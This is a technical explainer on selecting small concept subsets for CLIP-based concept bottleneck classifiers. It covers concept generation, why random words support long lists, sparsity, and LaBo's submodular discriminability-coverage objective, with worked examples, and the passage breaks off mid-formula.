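# Choosing small concept subsets for vision-language concept bottlenecks

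## Concept bottlenecks and the selection problem

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that computes every prediction solely from a layer of scores for human-readable concepts. For images, the concepts can be short text descriptions such as "black wingtips" or "bright red head", and the model scores the image on each one. A person who wants to know why the model classified a photograph as "white pelican" can look up which descriptions counted for that answer and which counted against it. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the design in 2020, with concepts that people had to define and annotate by hand. Later versions take the descriptions from a language model and the scores from a vision-language model, which removes the need for annotators. But a language model can easily generate thousands of descriptions, and nobody can read a classifier that uses them all, so a person or an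 algorithm has to choose which ones to include.

### From a photograph to a class

Most of this work relies on CLIP, a vision-language model that Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP's image and text encoders each turn their input into an embedding, a long list of numbers. OpenAI trained the encoders together on 400 million captioned images to match each image to its own caption among many. This training moves the embeddings of true pairs closer together and those of false pairs further apart. Images and texts share one space, where the angle between two embeddings indicates how well a picture and a phrase match.

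A concept score is the similarity between an image's embedding and a concept's text embedding. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, use the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, use the dot product, which equals the cosine when both embeddings have length 1. A linear layer then computes a weighted sum of the scores for each class, and the class with the highest sum is the prediction. Researchers train only these weights, using images labeled by class, and leave CLIP unchanged.

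In an example with invented numbers, a bottleneck with three concepts and three possible classes receives a photograph of a white pelican in flight. The image encoder embeds the photograph, the text encoder embeds each concept description, and the cosine similarities between the photograph and the three descriptions are 0.29, 0.18 and 0.27. The score for "bright red head" is well above zero although the bird has no red on it. This is normal because CLIP scores are positive in practice, and only the differences between them are informative.

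| Concept | Score | White pelican | Herring gull | Northern cardinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "black wingtips" | 0.29 | 40 × 0.29 = 11.6 | 50 × 0.29 = 14.5 | −20 × 0.29 = −5.8 |
| "bright red head" | 0.18 | −30 × 0.18 = −5.4 | −20 × 0.18 = −3.6 | 90 × 0.18 = 16.2 |
| "long yellow bill" | 0.27 | 60 × 0.27 = 16.2 | 40 × 0.27 = 10.8 | 10 × 0.27 = 2.7 |
| Total | | 22.4 | 21.7 | 13.1 |

In the table, the pelican wins narrowly because its 5.4-point lead over the gull on the bill outweighs the gull's 4.7-point lead on the other two concepts combined. If the bill in the picture is actually short and CLIP has scored it too high, a person can lower that one score to 0.23, which changes the prediction to the gull, by 20.1 to 20.0. Yan and colleagues corrected real mistakes on bird photographs this way, shifting a single score by 0.03.

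Some bottlenecks use CLIP's scores only indirectly. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) starts from any image network and trains a layer on top of it so that each output rises and falls with CLIP's score for one concept. A language model still writes the concepts and the final layer is still linear, so the problem of choosing concepts is the same.

The usual reference for accuracy is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on the image embeddings, without concepts. The gap between the probe and the bottleneck indicates how much accuracy is lost by classifying through text concepts. On 200 bird species, with all the training images, Yang and colleagues measured 84.54% for the probe and 81.90% for their bottleneck. Averaged over 11 datasets, the figures were 87.38% and 85.72%. However, their probe uses CLIP's image features from before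 the final projection into the shared image-text space, so it has access to information that the concept scores may have lost. Yan and colleagues use a different reference, a model with two linear layers and a middle layer as wide as the number of concepts. Gaps to the "black box" reported in different papers therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

### Where the candidates come from

The standard way to obtain concepts is to give a language model the name of a class and ask what it looks like. In their LaBo method, Yang and colleagues put each class name into five templates such as "describe the color of the …" and collected 500 sentences per class from GPT-3. A smaller language model then cut the sentences into short pieces, so "The hen is brown and has a white chest" became "brown" and "white chest". Generating the sentences took about five minutes and 20 cents per class.

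Yan and colleagues instead ask GPT-3 for useful visual features to distinguish the class in a photo, and they show it a worked answer about lemurs ("long tail", "large eyes", "clawed hands and feet") so that it replies with a list of short phrases. Oikarinen and colleagues use three prompts, one each for the most important features of a class, the things that commonly appear around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. Their pools can therefore include an object's surroundings as well as its parts.

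All three prompts contain the class name, and the language model tends to repeat it in its answer. Yang and colleagues replace the name with a general word, so that "leaves of the orange dahlia are long and narrow" becomes "leaves of the flower are long and narrow", and they delete concepts such as "a cake made of carrot" for the class carrot cake. Oikarinen and colleagues drop concepts whose text embeddings are too close to that of a class name, along with near-duplicates, phrases over 30 characters and concepts that barely activate on the training images. In one run on a thousand-class dataset, their filters cut 9,087 concepts to 4,380. This filtering has changed little since. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) describes a hierarchical bottleneck, but it still uses a language model to write candidates class by class, and it prepares the pool only by discarding class names and duplicates.

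Because each class has its own prompts, the candidate pool (all the concepts available before selection) grows in proportion to the number of classes. At 500 sentences per class, 200 bird species give 100,000 sentences. After selection, LaBo still keeps 50 concepts per class by default, which makes 10,000 for the birds and 50,000 for a dataset with a thousand classes. The 10,000 figure is the size of LaBo's finished bottleneck, though later work often presents it as the number of concepts the language model generated.

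Two recent methods build the pool from the image encoder instead. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few recurring patterns, and have a multimodal language model describe the patterns in words. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, also start from such patterns but select a subset first and name only the selected ones. They do this because careful naming, with edited test images to check whether a pattern follows colour or shape, is practical for a few dozen concepts but not for thousands.

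### The selection problem

Let *S* be the candidate pool and *K* the concept budget, the number of concepts allowed in the bottleneck. For a subset *C* of *S*, write *g<sub>C</sub>(x)* for the list of scores that image *x* receives on the concepts in *C*, and let *f* be the linear layer that turns this list into a class. The task is then:

choose *C* ⊆ *S* with |*C*| = *K*, and a layer *f*, so that the average loss *L*( *f*(*g<sub>C</sub>(x)*), *y* ) over labelled images (*x*, *y*) is as small as possible.

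The loss *L* is large when the model gives the true class *y* a low probability, so this formula rewards only accuracy. The limit *K*, along with whatever else a researcher adds, is meant to keep the result readable to a person. Yang and colleagues subtract from the loss a second function, *F*(*C*), that rates the quality of the chosen set. They first find a set with a high *F* and then train *f* on it, rather than optimising the two together. The quality of the choice therefore depends on how well *F* predicts which concepts will be useful to the classifier.

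An accurate concept list is not necessarily a readable one. The shortest accurate list would have one concept per class, such as "a white pelican" or "a herring gull", but these concepts would only repeat the labels they are meant to explain, so researchers filter out class names. Long lists can be accurate even when their concepts are meaningless. Yan and colleagues found that hundreds of random words support a classifier almost as well as hundreds of real descriptions. No formula in this literature fully captures whether a person can understand a list, so researchers use substitute criteria: few concepts, short phrases, no class names and no repetition.

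Trying every subset is out of the question. The number of ways to choose 32 concepts from 10,000 is the binomial coefficient

(10,000 choose 32) ≈ 3.6 × 10<sup>92</sup>,

and a computer that tested a billion subsets per second would need about 10<sup>76</sup> years. Ranking the concepts one at a time would be quick, but the value of a concept depends on its company. In the example above "long yellow bill" is decisive because nothing else favours the pelican over the gull; next to "huge yellow beak" it would add next to nothing. Practical methods therefore settle for a good set without a guarantee that it is the best one. Many are greedy: they add one concept at a time, each time the one that helps most given those already in. A greedy search for 32 concepts among 10,000 needs about 320,000 evaluations. Methods also differ in whether they fill a separate list for every class, as LaBo does,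 or one list for all classes together, as Yan and colleagues do.

### What "the number of concepts" can mean

Published figures for the size of a bottleneck can refer to the concepts in the whole model, to the concepts selected for each class, or to the concepts that affect one prediction. For the three methods with language-model pools, the figures on the bird dataset look like this:

| | In the whole model | Selected per class | With a nonzero weight for a given class |
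|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 10,000 | 50 | 10,000 |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | 211 | no fixed number | 25 to 35 |
| Yan and colleagues | 32 | no fixed number | up to 32 |

To account for one of LaBo's answers, a reader would have to inspect all 10,000 concepts in the last column, not just the 50 selected for that class. Yang and colleagues pass the weights through a softmax, whose outputs are always positive, so a concept selected for the arctic tern also adds at least a little to the total for the pelican. Because LaBo selects a fixed number of concepts per class, it also needs at least 200 concepts for 200 species. Yan and colleagues can use 32 because each of their concepts serves many species.

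Oikarinen and colleagues reach their low figure of 25 to 35 concepts per class by training the final layer with a penalty that drives most weights to exactly zero. Explaining why the model chose pelican over gull requires the weights for both classes, which can involve up to 70 different concepts. The experiments in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) directly control the number of concepts per prediction, called the "number of effective concepts".

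The number of concepts can also vary from image to image. Stammer and colleagues feed the selected concepts to the classifier one by one, in the order they were selected, and stop once its confidence in any class passes a threshold, so easy images use fewer concepts than hard ones. Gong and colleagues make the concept scores sparse instead of the weights. They write each image embedding as a weighted sum of a few concept embeddings and use the coefficients as concept scores, so a concept missing from the sum has a score of zero for that image, whatever weight the classes give it.

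A concept is removed from the bottleneck only when its weight is zero for every class. The thousand-class model of Oikarinen and colleagues has 4,505 concepts and about 4.5 million weights, of which 34,550, fewer than 1%, are nonzero. Each class has a short list of concepts to read, but a concept with zero weight for "lemon" may still matter for "orange", so a person checking the whole model may have to read thousands of descriptions.

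The effect of removing a concept also depends on whether the remaining weights are retrained. In the worked example, deleting "long yellow bill" and leaving the other weights unchanged moves the pelican from first place to last, with 6.2 points against 10.9 for the gull and 10.4 for the cardinal. Retraining would give the two remaining concepts new weights and might recover part of the loss. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) treats these as separate experiments, one that retrains the model on a reduced list and one that prunes the finished model. An accuracy figure for a "smaller bottleneck" is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

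### The datasets

The most common dataset is CUB-200-2011, or CUB, which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Many of the species differ only in a patch of colour or the shape of the bill, so they are hard to tell apart with a short list of concepts. CUB also includes human annotations of 312 concepts, such as "has wing color: blue", so researchers can compare a language model's descriptions with a list written by people.

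The other recurring datasets are these:

- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each consist of 60,000 small, low-resolution pictures, in 10 and 100 classes of everyday objects and animals.
- ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, and Yan and colleagues use a subset of 397 animal classes.
- Food-101 shows 101 dishes.
- Flower-102 shows 102 kinds of flower.
- FGVC-Aircraft shows aircraft, with about a hundred models as the classes.
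- Stanford Cars does the same for models of car.
- Oxford Pets covers breeds of cats and dogs.
- UCF-101 covers 101 human actions, such as archery and surfing.
- DTD has 47 classes of texture.
- HAM10000 has seven classes of skin lesion.
- RESISC45 has 45 kinds of scene in satellite images.
- Places365 covers 365 kinds of scene at ground level.

The datasets differ greatly in difficulty. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the linear probe reached 99.45% accuracy on Flower-102 but only 64.03% on FGVC-Aircraft. The version of CLIP matters about as much as many choices of method. With 32 concepts on CUB, Yan and colleagues obtained 60.27% with a smaller encoder (ViT-B/32) and 74.99% with a larger one (ViT-L/14). Accuracies from different papers are comparable only when the dataset and encoder are the same.

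## Why long lists work even with random words

### The experiment on bird photographs

Yan and colleagues turned to short lists after finding that random words did nearly as well as real descriptions. On CUB, they took concepts from three sources and trained a linear layer on the CLIP scores at several list lengths. GPT-3 supplied the real descriptions. They made the random concepts by stringing together one to five words drawn from the entire English vocabulary, and a set of near-synonyms by putting one to three random colours before "wings", as in "red wings" or "yellow wings".

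With 512 concepts, the random words reached 64.79% and the GPT-3 descriptions 67.64%. Halving the random list to 256 did little harm. With 64 concepts, the random words scored far lower than the GPT-3 concepts, which were chosen using the class labels and still reached 64.25%. The near-synonyms did worse than the random words on long lists but better on short ones.

The random words did about as well on the other seven datasets:

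| Dataset | Random words, 4 concepts | GPT-3, 4 concepts | Random words, long list | GPT-3, long list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 2.42% | 12.98% | 64.79% | 67.64% |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.26% | 60.30% | 92.81% | 93.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.17% | 16.13% | 77.40% | 77.55% |
| Flower-102 | 3.33% | 28.92% | 90.20% | 90.78% |
| Food-101 | 7.79% | 16.23% | 82.65% | 82.50% |
| Oxford Pets | 14.31% | 28.07% | 83.61% | 86.01% |
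| Stanford Cars | 5.06% | 13.41% | 75.09% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet animals | 3.78% | 8.81% | 75.12% | 75.75% |

The long lists have 512 concepts, except on Flower-102, Food-101 and Oxford Pets, where they are as long as the GPT-3 pool. The two long lists score within one percentage point of each other on six of the eight datasets. The gap is two to three points on CUB and Oxford Pets, so real descriptions may still have a small advantage on those two.

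### Why the meaning of the words drops out

Let *v* be an image embedding with *D* numbers, and let *T* be the matrix whose *K* rows are the text embeddings of the concepts. The concept scores are *Tv*. A linear probe computes *Wv* + *b*, with one row of *W* for each class. The bottleneck applies weights *A* to the scores and computes *ATv* + *b*. The two models give identical outputs for every image if *AT* = *W*.

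If *T* has rank *D*, meaning that *D* of its rows are linearly independent, such an *A* always exists. A matrix *T*<sup>+</sup>, the pseudoinverse, then satisfies *T*<sup>+</sup>*T* = *I*, and the choice *A* = *WT*<sup>+</sup> gives

*ATv* = *WT*<sup>+</sup>*Tv* = *Wv*.

This derivation does not depend on what the texts mean. The CLIP model in this experiment produces 512-dimensional embeddings, so any 512 phrases with linearly independent embeddings are enough.

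An example with *D* = 2 and invented numbers shows how this works. A pelican photograph has embedding (0.8, 0.6) and a gull photograph has embedding (0.28, 0.96). The probe subtracts the second number from the first and classifies the photograph as a pelican if the result is positive. The result is 0.2 for the pelican and −0.68 for the gull. The two concepts are "gravel Tuesday", with embedding (0.6, 0.8), and "spoon", with embedding (1, 0).

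| Photograph | "gravel Tuesday" | "spoon" | −1.25 × first + 1.75 × second | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pelican | 0.96 | 0.80 | −1.20 + 1.40 = 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gull | 0.936 | 0.28 | −1.17 + 0.49 = −0.68 | −0.68 |

With these weights, the bottleneck matches the probe on every possible image, and its explanation of a pelican is that the picture looks like a "spoon" and not much like a "gravel Tuesday". With "gravel Tuesday" alone, the rank is 1 and the bottleneck no longer matches the probe on every image. Another gull, at (0.352, 0.936), has the same score on that concept as the pelican, 0.96, so no weight on that score can separate the two birds, although the probe gives the gull −0.584.

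Yan and colleagues conjecture that random phrases work because their text embeddings are nearly orthogonal. The derivation requires only linear independence, but the angles between embeddings affect how large the weights must be. Suppose the two concepts are instead "red wings" at (0.6, 0.8) and "yellow wings" at (0.62, 0.785), which point in almost the same direction. They are still independent, so a solution exists, but its weights are −56.2 and 56. The pelican's two scores are 0.960 and 0.967, and the decision depends on that small difference. An error of 0.01 in one score would move the result by 0.56, well over the pelican's margin of 0.2. Training with early stopping, which Yan and colleagues use, may never reach such large weights.

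Hundreds of wing phrases share a noun and differ only in colour, so their embeddings probably spread along a few directions, and the three-hundredth phrase adds almost nothing to the first fifty. This redundancy matters less on a short list, because eight scores cannot cover 512 dimensions whatever the phrases are. A short list depends more on whether its few directions separate the classes. Bird species differ in colour, so wing phrases can help separate them, but there is no particular reason to expect a random phrase to line up with any difference between birds.

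### A theorem for random concepts

The rank argument gives a yes-or-no answer at *K* = *D*. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, worked out how large the error can be for shorter lists. They replace the text embeddings with a *K* × *D* matrix of independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The target is a single output of a linear probe, *w*·*v* + *b*, and a linear layer on the random scores approximates it as closely as possible. If the covariance matrix of the embeddings is positive definite, so that the embeddings vary in every direction, the expected squared error *E*(*K*) satisfies

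*E*(*K*) ≤ λ<sub>max</sub> (1 − *K*/*D*) ‖*w*‖² for *K* < *D*, and *E*(*K*) = 0 for *K* ≥ *D*.

Here λ<sub>max</sub> is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which is the variance of the embeddings along the direction in which they vary most. The proof treats the approximation as a least-squares problem. The *K* random directions span a randomly oriented *K*-dimensional subspace, and the layer can reproduce only the part of *w* inside it. Since no orientation is favoured, each of the *D* dimensions holds on average 1/*D* of the squared length of *w*, so the layer misses an average share of (*D* − *K*)/*D*. For several classes, the total error is the sum of the errors for each class.

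With 512 dimensions, the bound is still 87.5% of its starting value at 64 random concepts and 50% at 256. Yet Yan and colleagues lost little accuracy at 256. The bound is loose for real images because it covers the worst case for where the missing part of *w* lies, and because it concerns the numerical outputs, while accuracy depends only on which class scores highest. The theorem also applies to normally distributed directions, so it can only approximate the embeddings of English words.

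In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) give another reason why fewer than *D* concepts can suffice. Earlier work suggests that a neural network's internal activations stay close to a surface of much lower dimension than the full activation space. If the activations lie exactly in an *m*-dimensional linear subspace, *m* random concepts are enough to reconstruct them and copy the original classifier. This holds even if the concept scores first pass through an invertible squashing function such as tanh. On CIFAR-100, they compared frozen random projections with concept bottlenecks of the same size whose concepts came from annotated images, a knowledge graph or a GPT model. The bottlenecks with meaningful concepts were only marginally more accurate.

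### What a high accuracy leaves undecided

A long list of meaningful concepts and a long list of nonsense both lead to high accuracy, so high accuracy does not show that the concepts are meaningful. This applies to LaBo, which uses 10,000 concepts for CUB, many times the number of dimensions in a CLIP embedding. Its concepts may still be meaningful. For example, the score for "long yellow bill" may well track long yellow bills, but showing this requires a measurement other than class accuracy.

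Schmalwasser and colleagues measured this on synthetic images of single objects whose true shape, colour and texture they knew. They trained bottlenecks in the usual way, then replaced the final classifier with a fixed rule that picks the correct one of 36 classes whenever the concepts are correct. When the concept layer had learned its concepts from visually different pictures, such as abstract patterns, the trained classifier was 100% accurate and the fixed rule 21%. With the method of Srivastava and colleagues, the figures were 100% and 4%, barely above the 2.8% expected from guessing. That method takes its concept labels from an object detector trained on natural images, which had trouble with geometric shapes on a white background, so the 4% is weak evidence of its quality on photographs. On average, the two concept layers still predicted 77% and 85% of the concept labels correctly.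 The trained classifiers had learned to work around the errors, so their accuracy did not reveal them.

Researchers use the term leakage when a concept score carries information about the class that does not belong to the concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) measures leakage by ordering the concepts from least to most correlated with the class, according to human annotations, and then testing whether the model's scores predict the class better than the annotations of the same concepts do. Any surplus counts as leakage. The test requires annotated concepts, which CUB has but most of the other datasets lack.

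Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, tried to make accuracy depend on the choice of concept words. In their models, a trained layer predicts the concept scores from the features of a separate image network. When that layer was linear, the model exceeded 85% accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet even when the concepts were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. When they put a nonlinear function inside the layer, accuracy was about 25 points lower with irrelevant concepts than with relevant ones.

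This result limits the random-word finding only for models that predict concept scores with a nonlinear layer. If that layer predicted the scores for the random strings perfectly, the classifier would again receive a full-rank representation of the vision-language model's embedding, so the drop probably comes from the layer's failure to learn those scores accurately. A bottleneck that takes its scores directly from CLIP has no such layer, so the rank argument applies to it in full.

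Tapli and colleagues also propose a check that needs no classifier. For each image, they take the 100 highest-scoring concepts, turn the scores into proportions and compute the entropy, which is about 4.61 when all 100 are equal and lower when a few stand out. On the ImageNet subset, GPT-3's concepts averaged 3.66 and random strings 4.57. The gap was much narrower on CUB, where human-written concepts averaged 4.31 and random strings 4.55. A low value indicates that the concepts respond selectively to images, but not that they respond to the right ones.

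The failure of random words on short lists is weaker evidence for the value of meaningful concepts than it appears. The comparison by Yan and colleagues used class labels to select the GPT-3 concepts but drew the random phrases without any selection, so it mixes the effect of meaning with the effect of selection. Selection made a large difference on CUB, where eight GPT-3 concepts reached 31.67% accuracy when selected with labels and 7.02% when sampled at random from the same pool. A cleaner test would apply the same selection method to an equally large pool of nonsense phrases.

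### Sparse and positive weights

The solution *A* = *WT*<sup>+</sup> generally gives every class a nonzero weight on every concept. If a class may use only five concepts, it can match the probe only if its row of *W* lies in the span of five text embeddings, which is five dimensions out of 512, so the rank argument no longer guarantees a match. However, the five concepts can be any on the list, and a long list of random directions contains many possible sets of five. The theorem of Srivastava and colleagues does not cover this choice, because its *K* counts all the concepts in the layer.

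Their experiments do. They limited the final layer to an average of five nonzero weights per class and compared random directions with trained concepts:

| Image network | Dataset | Random directions | Oikarinen and colleagues | Srivastava and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | CIFAR-10 | 67.55% | 84.05% | 88.55% |
| CLIP | CIFAR-100 | 29.52% | 56.52% | 65.73% |
| CLIP | ImageNet | 18.04% | 52.88% | 59.74% |
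| CLIP | CUB | 25.37% | 31.35% | 60.38% |
| Network trained on CUB | CUB | 68.91% | 53.51% | 75.79% |

With CLIP, trained concepts beat random ones under the limit, although by only six points for Oikarinen and colleagues on CUB. In the last row, random directions beat their concepts by 15 points and come within eight points of the unrestricted network, which scores 76.70%. That network had already learned to tell the 200 species apart, so many directions in its feature space probably separate some species from the rest. A sparse layer is therefore a useful safeguard only if the classes can't already be read easily from the image features.

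The number of random directions available also matters. In the same comparison, the method of Yan and colleagues scored 3.63% on CUB with CLIP, far below the random directions. But it had only five concepts shared across all 200 species, while the random layer could pick a different five out of 512 for each species.

Requiring positive weights does not by itself rule out nonsense concepts. A classifier only compares the classes' totals, so adding the same amount to every class's weight on a concept leaves the prediction unchanged, and any negative weights can be removed this way. In the two-dimensional example, the pelican has weights of −1.25 and 1.75 and the gull implicitly has 0 and 0. Adding 1.25 to both classes' weights on "gravel Tuesday" gives the pelican 0 and 1.75 and the gull 1.25 and 0. For the pelican photograph, the totals become 1.40 and 1.20, with the same difference of 0.20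 as before. The softmax in LaBo also keeps each weight below 1, which limits how far apart two totals can be.

Requiring weights to be both positive and sparse is a much stricter condition. With 200 species, removing one species' negative weight on a concept means giving the other 199 a positive weight, so the layer is no longer sparse. Under both restrictions, each species needs a handful of concepts that count in its favour, and no concepts can count against it. This should be harder with random phrases than with real descriptions, but none of these experiments tested random phrases in a layer with both restrictions.

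## Discriminability and coverage as a submodular objective

LaBo's quality function *F* has to rate a list of concepts before there is a trained classifier to test it on. It has two parts. Discriminability is high when a concept's scores differ between classes, and coverage is high when the chosen concepts resemble the candidates left out. Yang and colleagues' slides on the method illustrate the problem each part addresses. "This is an animal" is true of too many classes to help tell them apart, and "Gills are bright pink" adds nothing to "Pink gills".

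### The formula

Since LaBo fills a separate list for each class, let *S<sub>y</sub>* be the candidates that GPT-3 wrote for class *y* and *C<sub>y</sub>* the *k* concepts to keep. Let *X<sub>y</sub>* be the training images of the class, *x* the embedding of one image and *t<sub>c</sub>* the text embedding of concept *c*. The similarity between a class and a concept is the average concept score over the images of that class:

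sim(*y*, *c*) = (1 / |*X<sub>y</sub>*|) Σ<sub>*x* ∈ *X<sub>y</sub>*</sub> *x* · *t<sub>c</sub>*

Dividing by the total over all *N* classes turns these averages into proportions that add up to 1:

*p*(*y* | *c*) = sim(*y*, *c*) / Σ<sub>*y*′</sub> sim(*y*′, *c*)

The discriminability of the concept is the negative entropy of the proportions:

*D*(*c*) = Σ<sub>*y*′</sub> *p*(*y*′ | *c*) log *p*(*y*′ | *c*)

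*D*(*c*) equals −log *N* when the concept matches all classes equally well, and it rises towards 0 as the proportions concentrate on a single class. With three classes and natural logarithms, the lowest value is about −1.10.

Coverage compares texts with texts and ignores the images. Let φ(*c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub>) be the cosine between the text embeddings of two concepts. For every candidate in the pool, LaBo finds the most similar concept on the list and adds up these similarities. Yang and colleagues combine the two parts with weights α and β:

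*F*(*C<sub>y</sub>*) = α Σ<sub>*c* ∈ *C<sub>y</sub>*</sub> *D*(*c*) + β Σ<sub>*c*<sub>1</sub> ∈ *S<sub>y</sub>*</sub> max<sub>*c*<sub>2</sub> ∈ *C<sub>y</sub>*</sub> φ(*c*<sub>1</sub>, *c*<sub>2</sub>)

The second sum is a facility-location function, named after the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. Here the candidates are the customers and the chosen concepts are the warehouses. The function adds up each candidate's similarity to its closest chosen concept, so one candidate that resembles nothing on the list lowers the total only slightly. Yang and colleagues describe the term as "minimax", but a minimax objective would limit the distance of the worst-served candidate.

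LaBo runs its selection with the software package described in *apricot* (2019). The memory use of facility location grows with the square of the number of candidates. Working class by class keeps this manageable, since a pool of 500 candidates needs 250,000 similarities, while a single pool of 500,000 for ImageNet would need 250 billion.

### Submodular functions and the greedy guarantee

The gain of a concept *c*, given a list *A*, is *F*(*A* ∪ {*c*}) − *F*(*A*). A function is submodular if gains never grow as the list does: for any lists *A* ⊆ *B* and any concept *c* outside *B*,

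*F*(*A* ∪ {*c*}) − *F*(*A*) ≥ *F*(*B* ∪ {*c*}) − *F*(*B*).

A function is monotone if no gain is negative, so that adding a concept never lowers the total.

Coverage is submodular because a new concept improves a candidate's coverage only if it is more similar to that candidate than every concept already on the list, and adding to the list never lowers the similarity it must exceed. The sum of *D* values satisfies the definition with equality, since each concept adds the same amount regardless of which others are on the list. Buchbinder and Feldman (2017) note in *Submodular Functions Maximization Problems* that sums and non-negative multiples of submodular functions are also submodular. Yang and colleagues claim this for any linear combination, which is too broad because a negative weight would turn diminishing returns into increasing ones. This doesn't affect LaBo, because its α and β are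 never negative.

In these terms, the greedy algorithm adds the concept with the largest gain at each step, up to *k* concepts. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that, if *F* is submodular and monotone and the empty list has value 0, then

*F*(greedy list) ≥ [1 − (1 − 1/*k*)<sup>*k*</sup>] · *F*(best list) ≥ (1 − 1/*e*) · *F*(best list).

The last factor is about 0.632. The proof tracks the gap in value between the current list and the best list. Adding all *k* concepts of the best list to the current one would close the gap, because *F* is monotone. By submodularity, the separate gains of those concepts add up to at least the gap, so one of them closes at least 1/*k* of it. The greedy algorithm picks a concept with at least that gain, so each step leaves at most 1 − 1/*k* of the gap, and *k* steps leave at most (1 − 1/*k*)<sup>*k*</sup> of the initial gap.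 The guarantee is 75% of the best list's value for two concepts and 63.6% for 50.

The greedy algorithm does no better than this bound on some functions, but it does much better on most problems. The guarantee applies only to the value of *F*. A list with 90% of the best possible *F* may give a more or less accurate classifier than the list with the highest *F*.

The theorem also requires non-negative similarities. *Optimization of submodular functions* states that facility location is monotone when all its values are non-negative, and *apricot* also requires non-negative entries. A negative cosine between two texts would violate this condition, but this is unlikely for short English phrases in CLIP.

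### A selection worked by hand

Suppose there are three classes, and GPT-3 has written five candidate concepts for the white pelican. LaBo may keep two of them. All numbers are invented. The first table gives the average concept scores and the resulting discriminability, *D*(*c*). Its last column adds log 3 ≈ 1.0986 to each *D*(*c*) to make the differences easier to see.

| Candidate | White pelican | Herring gull | Northern cardinal | *D*(*c*) | *D*(*c*) + log 3 |
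|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "long yellow bill" | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −1.0790 | 0.0196 |
| "huge yellow beak" | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −1.0822 | 0.0164 |
| "black wingtips" | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.20 | −1.0903 | 0.0083 |
| "white feathers" | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | −1.0934 | 0.0052 |
| "large white bird" | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.22 | −1.0951 | 0.0035 |

For "long yellow bill", the scores add up to 0.70 and the proportions are 0.429, 0.286 and 0.286. Their entropy is 1.079, so *D*(*c*) is −1.079.

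The second table gives the cosines between the texts. The last column is the coverage of a list that contains only the concept in that row.

| | bill | beak | wingtips | feathers | bird | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "long yellow bill" | 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 3.70 |
| "huge yellow beak" | 0.90 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 3.75 |
| "black wingtips" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 3.60 |
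| "white feathers" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.70 | 3.70 |
| "large white bird" | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1 | 3.55 |

With discriminability alone, the greedy algorithm picks the two concepts with the highest *D* values, "long yellow bill" and "huge yellow beak", which name the same feature. Neither separates the gull from the cardinal, since the two birds each average 0.20 on both concepts.

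With coverage alone, the first pick is "huge yellow beak", with a score of 3.75. It already represents "long yellow bill" with a similarity of 0.90, so adding "long yellow bill" would raise the score by only 0.10. Adding "white feathers" gains 0.40 by representing itself, 0.20 on "black wingtips" and 0.05 on "large white bird". This total of 0.65 is the largest gain, so "white feathers" is the second pick.

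To combine the two parts, we set α = 50 and β = 1 and use the shifted values from the first table. Each cell below shows discriminability plus coverage, in that order.

| Candidate | Gain as first pick | Gain after "long yellow bill" |
|---|---|---|
| "long yellow bill" | 0.98 + 3.70 = 4.68 | already chosen |
| "huge yellow beak" | 0.82 + 3.75 = 4.57 | 0.82 + 0.15 = 0.97 |
| "black wingtips" | 0.42 + 3.60 = 4.02 | 0.42 + 0.60 = 1.02 |
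| "white feathers" | 0.26 + 3.70 = 3.96 | 0.26 + 0.70 = 0.96 |
| "large white bird" | 0.17 + 3.55 = 3.72 | 0.17 + 0.50 = 0.67 |

The result is "long yellow bill" and "black wingtips", with a total of 5.70. Checking all ten pairs confirms that this is the best. The bill separates the pelican from the other two birds, and the wingtips separate the cardinal from the other two. The margins are narrow, however. With α = 100, the second pick would again be "huge yellow beak", so the outcome depends heavily on the weights a researcher sets.

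### A sign error that does no harm

Yang and colleagues call *F* monotone, but the formula as written may not be. *D*(*c*) is never positive, so adding a concept lowers *F* whenever this penalty is larger than the gain in coverage. In the example, the unshifted objective is −50.2 after the first pick and −104.2 after the second. The empty list scores highest on this objective, and the theorem doesn't apply.

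Adding log *N* to every *D*(*c*) removes the negative values, because entropy cannot exceed log *N*. Every list of *k* concepts gains the same amount, αk log *N*, so the best list stays the best. The greedy algorithm also makes the same picks, because each candidate's gain rises by α log *N* at every step. LaBo's selections therefore need no correction, and the 63% guarantee holds for the shifted objective. The guarantee does not carry over to the original values as a percentage, because the shift moves the zero point.

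### What *D*(*c*) rewards

The *D* values in the example lie within 0.02 of each other, although "long yellow bill" scores half as much again on the pelican as on the other birds. CLIP scores differ little between classes, so the proportions are always close to equal and the entropies bunch together near their maximum. In this range a simpler formula gives nearly the same result. Write each proportion as (1 + δ)/*N*, where δ is the relative deviation of that class from the average. Expanding the logarithm for small δ gives

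*D*(*c*) + log *N* ≈ ½ × (average of δ² over the classes) = ½ (*s*/*m*)²,

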